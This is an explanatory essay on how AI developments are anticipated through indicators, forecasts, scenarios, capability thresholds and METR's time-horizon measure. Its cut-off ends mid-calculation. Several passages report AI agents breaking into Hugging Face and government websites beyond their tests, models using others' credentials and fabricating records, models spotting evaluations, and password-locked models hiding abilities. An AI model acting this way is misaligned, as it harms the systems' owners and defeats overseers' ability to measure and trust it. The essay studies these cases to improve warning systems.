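# Early warning, forecasting and scenarios: how AI developments are anticipated, and how each method fails

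## What are early warning, forecasting and scenario methods for?

Early warning, forecasting and scenario planning are three ways of thinking about future events. Intelligence agencies, research institutes and oil companies first developed them for wars, new technologies and markets. Governments, researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now apply them to AI, whose abilities can change within months, while a law or a school curriculum takes years to change.

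People use early warning to find out whether something is about to happen. They monitor *indicators*, which are observable quantities or events that tend to come before the development they worry about. They may also set a *threshold* for an indicator, the level at which someone should raise the alarm or take an agreed action. They hope to gain *lead time*, the interval between the warning and the event. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, drew on about twenty-five years of warning work in US intelligence to distinguish indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that an adversary would probably take before attacking, and an indication is evidence that the adversary is taking it. For AI, "a model finishes a multi-week software project on its own" could be an indicator, and a test in which a model did so would be an indication.

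People use forecasting to estimate how likely an outcome is and when to expect it. A *forecast* gives a probability, a number or a date for an outcome defined precisely enough for others to check later. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to check. "There is a 60% chance that US regulators will approve a drug designed by AI before 2030" could be checked if "designed by AI" were defined. The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast looks. Surveys of experts also produce probabilities and dates, but *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) advises reading these as evidence of what experts believe now, because the estimates could all be wrong in the same way.

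Scenarios help people decide what to prepare for. A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Planners usually write several and often give them no probabilities. At Shell, the oil company that made the method famous, planners wanted scenarios to be plausible first of all, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) gives a reason not to use forecasts instead. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow's world will resemble today's, so their forecasts work until the world changes in a major way, which is when errors do the most harm. Military planners may disagree about the odds of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one anyway, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend treating advanced AI the same way. (Language models drafted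 most of that RAND review, and researchers directed and checked it.) Some writers combine scenarios and forecasts in a *scenario forecast*, a single detailed story with dates that they offer as close to their best guess.

| | Early warning | Forecasting | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Alert people soon enough to act | Put odds and dates on stated outcomes | Prepare for several different futures |
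| Usual forecast horizon | Months | One to about five years | A decade or more |
| Data | Current readings of chosen indicators, against their normal level | Past trends, base rates, judgements of experts and crowds | Slow trends, open uncertainties, history, imagination |
| Form of output | An alert, or a judgement that no threat is in sight | A probability, number or date, ideally with a range | A small set of narratives, sometimes with signs to watch for |
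| What counts as success | The people who can act know in time, and false alarms stay rare enough that they still listen | Over many forecasts, stated probabilities match what happens and beat a simple rule | Plans hold up in more than one future, even if no scenario comes true |

The horizons in the table are conventions, and fast progress in AI compresses them. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Metaculus uses a less demanding definition than many others, but the可 forecast still went from about 50 years away, a horizon suited to scenarios, to about seven. Near-term developments are also coming close together. Four leading AI companies each released a major model between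 17 November and 11 December 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment, needed two interim updates that autumn. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, yearly reviews will come too late to inform decisions, and monitoring will have to look more like quantitative finance, with many indicators tracked constantly.

### Where the methods come from

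Strategic warning became a separate branch of intelligence after Pearl Harbor and in the early Cold War. According to Grabo, US agencies began in about 1948 to list the steps that the Soviet Union might take before starting a war, and they made similar lists for Berlin, Southeast Asia and the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s. *A Watchman for All Seasons*, Davis's CIA article on the craft, describes an analyst who checks fragments of news against such a list and grows uneasy when several indicators leave their normal range at once. As an example of a satisfactory warning, Davis cites the warning staff's judgement, some weeks before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, that the troops were militarily ready to do so if the Kremlin chose. The warning gave no date. Grabo explains that a date would have been hard to give because some of the invading units had moved to the border in early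 May and then waited there for more than three months.

Numerical forecasting has many roots. The most important for expert judgement about technology is the Delphi method, devised at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, is an early published account. Experts answer questionnaires in several rounds. Between rounds the organisers send back a summary of the group's answers without names, and at the end they report a statistical result (Dalkey 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*). Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, put 82 respondents through four rounds on six topics, including automation, looking up to fifty years ahead. In one round, the median date by which experts gave chemical control of hereditary defects an even chance was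 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. In the next round the median was 2000 and the range had narrowed to 1989 to 2015. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the change came from better wording of the question rather than from learning. RAND later published a review by one of its own researchers, Sackman (1974), *Delphi Assessment*, which called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

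Scenarios also came out of RAND. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, then a defence analyst there, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. A parallel French school formed around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, who also answered Gordon and Helmer's questionnaires. In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise about the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, describes the two possible futures it produced, one of free trade and steady growth and the other of tension, protectionism and state control. Wack later claimed that Shell's 1972 scenarios had let the company foresee the oil-price jump of 1973–74. *Ghost in a Shell* treats that claim as part of a legend. It argues that Shell used scenarios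 to influence how its managers and Western governments pictured the future of oil, as well as to prepare for that future.

### One subject as three questions

AI systems can find flaws in widely used software, such as web browsers and operating systems. A security agency's early-warning desk might ask whether attackers are about to exploit such flaws faster than software makers and their customers can close them. Its analysts could track the number of days between the release of a fix and the first working attack, and how well new models that anyone can download score at finding flaws. They would raise the alarm if the number of days fell below the time a typical hospital needs to install a fix.

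A forecaster would need a narrower question, such as how likely it is that, by 31 December 2027, attackers will have broken into at least 1,000 organisations through a flaw that an AI system found first. Somebody would still have to count the organisations and decide how to establish that an AI found the flaw. Those choices can change the answer as much as any view about AI does.

A scenario planner might ask what a government should be ready for in 2035 if finding software flaws costs almost nothing. In one scenario, software makers use AI to check every line of code before release, and serious flaws become rare. In another, the makers of cheap cameras and medical pumps go bankrupt, leaving millions of devices that nobody will repair, and AI finds the flaws in them for anyone who asks. A rule that makes manufacturers set aside money for future repairs might be an inexpensive precaution in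 the first scenario and essential in the second. The government can learn this without estimating how likely either scenario is.

### Capability, deployment and impact

Any of these questions can mislead if it confuses capability, deployment and impact. *Capability* is what AI systems can do, *deployment* is how far people use them, and *impact* is what that use changes in the world. For example, a model that finds serious software flaws in a test has shown a capability. Deployment is how many software makers and attackers routinely run such models. Impact is seen in the number of break-ins, which could rise or fall.

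A method can work well for anticipating one kind of AI development and badly for another. Researchers measure capabilities often and in numbers, so forecasters have a trend to work with. But a forecaster who correctly predicts how well AI systems will score at finding software flaws could still be far off on the number of break-ins, which also depends on how quickly administrators install fixes and whether attackers were short of flaws to begin with. Early warning is difficult because a new capability first exists inside the company that built it, where outsiders cannot see it. Break-ins are easier to observe, but by the time they increase, there is little time left to prepare. Scenario writers can explore how hospitals or insurers might respond to a capability, but their scenarios are a poor guide to when it will arrive.

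The gap between capability and impact has sometimes been very long. Sarma and colleagues, who divide AI's progress into nearly the same stages, cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also warn against relying on that precedent, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 seem to disagree but could both be right.

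Survey answers show a similar gap. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while for full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of the 69-year difference presumably reflects the time employers would need to adopt the machines. The wording also contributes, because respondents give quite different dates when researchers phrase much the same question differently.

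Which developments to watch therefore depends on the decision being made. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it, so safety measures should be based on what AI systems can do. Labour and education policy can wait for signs of economic change.

### Benchmarks and the task time horizon

Most numbers about AI capability come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach, and the test could no longer show much progress. Leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release. Scores can also mislead when the test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

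The *task time horizon* is an attempt at a scale with more room. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research non-profit updates as it tests new models, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, more than a hundred in all, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent (a model with tools that works through a task step by step) then tries each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

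p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds, β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter: if β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

This measure is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are skilled but new to the job, like freelance contractors. The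 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work. The time horizon therefore measures capability in a few fields and is a weak guide to how many jobs AI will change.

It also becomes unreliable for the most capable models. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. By May the strongest models were too capable for the larger set as well, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Forecasters who extrapolate the trend now start from the measurements METR trusts least.

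### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters have a standard way to score predictions using simple arithmetic. Suppose a software company has issued an emergency security fix in seven months out of every ten. That 70% is the *base rate*, how often a type of event happens in general, before anyone examines the particular case. If a forecaster who knows nothing else gives a 70% chance of a fix in each of the next ten months, and fixes arrive in seven, her *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is perfect.

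The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the seven months with a fix she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and in the other three (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Her average is 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Suppose a colleague who has studied the company's code gives 90% before each month with a fix and 10% before each month without one. He averages 0.01. His forecasts are far more useful than hers, although his calibration is worse because the events he put at 90% happened every time. She can be well calibrated while knowing very little, because she only needs to know how often a fix comes.

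Scenarios and warnings have no comparably simple measure. Most scenarios don't include a probability to put into the formula. A warning may lead a company to fix a flaw before anyone attacks, and the record then looks the same as if the alarm had been false. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into plain successes and failures at all. Warnings are also hard to judge because they have to reach somebody. For Grabo, an analyst who sees an attack coming but fails to get the message to a policymaker has not given a warning.

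## How does an early-warning system for AI work?

Most of the work of early warning comes before there is anything to warn about. People have to decide what they fear, what they will watch and what they will do. Take the fear that an AI system could break into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding it. The work then has six steps:

1. Name the development precisely, for example "a model breaks into many well-protected systems with no human help".
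2. Find what must come before it. The model would have to find flaws that nobody has reported, turn them into working attacks and link several attacks together.
3. Choose indicators, such as the share of recently reported browser flaws for which a model can write a working attack.
4. Set a threshold, perhaps half of those flaws.
5. Measure at intervals, for example every three months and before each release.
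6. Fix in advance who acts. If the model passes the threshold, a named executive withholds it from customers until the security team has finished an agreed list of work.

### Choosing canaries

Coal miners used canaries to warn them of unsafe air. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) call a milestone in AI research a canary if it would warn of a larger change to come. Their method, first published in 2021, identifies what must come before a feared event. The organisers ask experts for milestones on the way to the event. The experts then draw a causal map, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow progress on B. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a canary because reaching it allows progress on many others. A bottleneck, which prevents progress towards something important until it is reached, is also a canary.

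The organisers should ask people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, but she can list the faults of the methods she uses every day. Fixing each fault then becomes a milestone.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples is the use of AI to manipulate voters. The organisers would start by asking people who try to sway voters online, such as campaign managers and operators of fake accounts, what holds them back. If the answer was that people stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot, the bots' poor command of language would be a bottleneck. Next, a workshop of machine-learning researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would map the skills a convincing bot needs and how those skills depend on one another. The linguists and biologists would contribute their knowledge of the order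 in which language skills usually develop. The group would vote on any link it could not agree on. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that sentiment analysis, in which software judges the feeling a text expresses, might turn out to be a canary. A regulator could then monitor research on it or restrict access to it.

They never held that workshop. For their other example, human-level AI, they used interviews with 25 experts but drew the map themselves. One of the three canaries they proposed was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it. They accept that only trials can show how accurate the method is. They also see a risk that a good map of milestones could serve as a research plan and speed up the development people fear. A canary is useful only if some time passes between reaching that milestone and the danger. The method assumes this delay exists but does not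 estimate its length.

### Thresholds and if-then commitments

AI companies also work backwards from the harm. Google analyses the main ways a model could cause severe harm, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Reaching the level triggers safeguards. Policy researchers call this kind of promise an *if-then commitment*. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the tests then work as tripwires, and nobody has to predict when a model will reach the level.

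OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented route to severe harm. Google added lower "tracked" levels in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans.

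| Threshold | If a model can... | then the company... |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | help people with basic technical training to create known threats | tightens security, and adds safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat without human help | halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
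| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | does the same as for High in biology, and guards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
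| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tracked | help groups with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards before outside release |
| Google, the same weapons, cyberattack or manipulation, critical | add to expected harm on a severe scale | secures the model against theft, and requires a written safety case before outside release |
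| Google, stealth and situational awareness, tracked | evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | reviews the risk periodically, including risk from internal use, and adds monitoring if needed |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | keeps its filters, access controls and defences against theft at least as strong as they are |
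| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need | extends those protections to more uses, and advises policymakers on early detection |
| Anthropic, sabotage | plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, where people rely on it heavily | publishes its assessment of the model's abilities, tendencies and overall risk |

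All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who can hold back a product are also responsible for its commercial success. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve cover accountability and nine cover how often to test, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

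Anthropic has retreated from a promise to pause. Its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but the change means that a model can cross a threshold without the strictest measures following.

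Thresholds shared by all developers would ease this problem, and OpenAI proposed some in late 2026. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

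Government AI safety institutes could do some of the checking. Institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous capabilities before release, but they often depend on companies to give them access. Google, for example, was taking part in a voluntary US process for access before release when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI, but Mengesha and colleagues find that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

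### OpenAI's alarm of August 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. In early August, a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, showed large gains in programming and hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

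OpenAI raised this alarm before it had proof. Google also could not rule out that Argon had reached several thresholds, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Acting before a danger is ruled out makes sense when proof takes weeks, as it did for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks on known flaws. The testers worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they collected 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September.

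OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the alarm. It added extra protections, listed in its *Safety overview* (2026), including monitoring of all outside use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI could move so quickly partly because it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every release since February. The High rating had come about six months before the Critical one and served as advance notice.

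Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. This kept the promise only if those controls were the safeguards that the framework meant.

When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits on Astra's hacking skills also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

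### How early must the alarm sound?

An early-warning system must go off before a model reaches the danger level, because people need time to respond. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. These thresholds should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the gap has to be. Suppose a capability doubles every d months, testers measure it every T months, and a response takes R months. In the worst case the capability reaches the alarm level just after a test. The testers find out T months later, and the response is ready R months after that. Meanwhile the capability has grown by a factor of 2^((T+R)/d). For the response to be ready in time, the alarm level A must therefore be no higher than

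A = Θ / 2^((T+R)/d)

where Θ is the danger threshold. If the capability doubles every four months, and testing and response each take six, there is time for three doublings, so the alarm must sound at one eighth of the threshold. For a danger threshold of 40 hours on the task time horizon, that would be five hours.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Response time | Alarm level as a share of the threshold |
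|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 30% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 71% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 24 months | 0.6% |

Cutting a month from the time between tests helps as much as cutting a month from the response, and is probably easier. The last row might describe a government that has to pass a law first. It would have to act when the model had less than a hundredth of the dangerous capability and looked harmless. A better plan is to prepare the law, staff and budget beforehand, so that the response is short. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 possible government responses against a set of AI crises. They judged that in most cases a government could not use the response in time unless it had prepared, though they regard these ratings as illustrative.

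Overestimating the doubling time can leave too little time to respond. Suppose testers set the alarm at one eighth of the threshold because they expect the capability to double every four months, but it actually doubles every three. It will then rise from the alarm level to the threshold in nine months. Six of those months may pass before a test detects that it has reached the alarm level, which leaves three months for a response that takes six.

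The formula also needs a measure for which doubling is meaningful, such as a time horizon. It would not work with a benchmark score, because a score of 60% cannot double. An early alarm can make up for a weak measuring tool. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so testers could say with confidence that a model had passed five hours, but not that it had passed 40.

An early-warning system doesn't require predicting where AI will be in 2035. The growth rate has to hold only for T + R months (a year in the first example), and the testers don't need to know why the capability is growing or how it will affect the economy. But they are still making a short-range forecast, and a sudden jump in ability would make it wrong.

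### Watching for impacts

To warn of impacts as well as capabilities, analysts need records of events in the world.

Incident databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on press reports. A rise in its entries could mean more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering the subject. A rate, such as incidents per million users, is a better indicator than a total, and the first case of a new kind may matter more than either. Mengesha and colleagues write that incident databases sort failures by cause and harm but not by remedy, so they do little to help officials decide what to do. Some governments now require companies to report serious incidents, which should make the records less dependent on the press.

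Security analysts have better data. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each disclosed software flaw an identifying number, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. The number of disclosed flaws is an ambiguous warning sign because it also rises when defenders use AI to find and fix them. The share of flaws that attackers exploit and the time from disclosure to first attack measure harm more directly.

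Employment data come from household surveys, payroll records and job advertisements. Advertisements may change first, because an employer can stop hiring long before dismissing anyone. Analysts can separate the effect of AI from an ordinary downturn by comparing occupations in which AI can do much of the work with similar ones in which it cannot. They also have to allow for sampling error. If a monthly survey reaches 2,000 young graduates and 5% of them are unemployed, sampling error can move that figure by about one percentage point either way. An analyst might need several months of data to be sure of a one-point rise, and those months count as part of T in the lead-time formula.

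### Dangers nobody listed

An early-warning system can only watch for dangers that somebody has put on its list. OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of jobs would probably fail the last test, however large it became. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific dangers that people can name and measure. OpenAI does keep a second list for dangers it cannot yet measure well or that might weaken its safeguards, such as a model that deliberately does badly on tests, but someone had to think of those too. The canaries method has the same limit. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that citizens affected by AI could help choose which events to worry about.

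British pandemic planning shows that a government can expect the right kind of threat and still prepare poorly for it. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues describe how the government's preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They also note that the UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes many of the AI dangers that would take longest to prepare for.

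A developer can also anticipate a danger but watch for it in the wrong place. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the sandboxes, or sealed test environments, meant to contain it. But the company concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In July 2026, during a test meant to measure hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The agents' actions, rather than a capability score, prompted the pause.

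Some precautions work without a list of possible dangers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so its staff don't have to guess everything a model might do online. Incident reports can also reveal a danger that nobody listed, because a witness can describe what went wrong without having a category for it. But by then the first harm has usually happened, so the lead time is only the time until the next one.

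## Why do warnings about AI come late, prove false or go unheeded?

A warning can fail even when the danger has been identified and given an indicator and a threshold. Testers may measure too little and miss the danger, or raise the alarm over a harmless model. Sometimes the evidence fits two explanations equally well. People may also receive a correct warning and do nothing. All of these problems have partial remedies, but the remedies conflict, since a more sensitive test misses fewer dangers but produces more false alarms.

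### Tests that find too little

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7% of them. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model solved 78.7%. Anyone who had tested it only without those words would have reported that it was bad at arithmetic, and its users would soon have discovered that it could do much better.

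*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. METR does this on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test. Its staff choose the software through which the model uses its tools and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough room to finish its work and whether it cheated. This takes at least one or two weeks per model, and METR doesn't test every model. In May 2026 it had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, which left gaps in its chart for anyone relying on it for a warning.

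A low score therefore shows only the least a model can do, and testers need a way to find out what else it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tried one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered it. This is probably the best remedy available, because someone who stole a model could do the same. But it requires retraining the model, which outside testers often don't have permission to do.

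### Models that suspect a test

Elicitation becomes harder when a model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI has found that this ability grows with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily detect inconsistent replies from a simulated tool, or an obstacle that looks deliberately placed, so a model may see through a test that its predecessor took to be real. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

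*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved at similar moments in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects the warnings it meets during a long task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, which is the opposite of the usual fear that a model will behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

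The likely explanation is that the models were guessing what the test was for. In some attempts, the model guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions, and these succeeded much less often than attempts in which the model guessed correctly. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, while telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its score strongly in opposite directions. The test cases were approximately matched to real ones, but the result suggests that awareness of testing can cause false alarms as well as misses.

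OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, which seems the right remedy, though an incomplete one. It also gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But watching real use is limited as a form of early warning, because somebody must already be using the model. It helps most while the only users are the company's own staff.

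### The ceiling of METR's tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if some of its test tasks are too hard for the model. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 15 months to grow from 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that when the estimate was about 14.5 hours, adding or removing a single task might have moved it to 8 or 20.

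METR (2026) explains why the number is so fragile. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR fits one curve to all the results, so a model's failures on very easy tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. The analyst recalculated the estimate as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

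Leaving out the tasks METR has published lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. The task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and METR's figures for the longest tasks are probably too high.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the models of the time, but Opus 4.6 came out the next month. Adding more hard tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. A contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion, points out that even the existing, incomplete human timings took several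 researcher-years.

METR extended its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This avoids one ceiling on what tests can measure, but human scoring is slow, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

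When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, the result caused alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that the model had reached the ceiling only because METR requires 50% success. If METR required 80% or 95%, he argues, the same tasks would leave plenty of room to measure further progress. A higher threshold makes sense for an employer who wants dependable work, but not for a warning about misuse, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would succeed at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time.

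The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger programmers tended to take the harder tasks, but this remains untested.

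The doubling time is fairly solid, so an alarm set at a low level, where the tasks still measure ability reliably, remains useful. Testers can also act on the upper limit of the interval. If the danger threshold were 40 hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would be safely below it, but the upper limit of 66 hours would be well above it. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra, would have had to raise the alarm.

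### How many alarms are false?

A company that follows this rule will often be wrong. How often depends on the test's *hit rate* (the share of dangerous models it flags), its *false-alarm rate* (the share of harmless models it flags) and the *base rate* (the share of models that are dangerous).

Suppose that 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. On average it flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones. Of 11.6 alarms, then, 1.8 are true:

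P(dangerous | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.155

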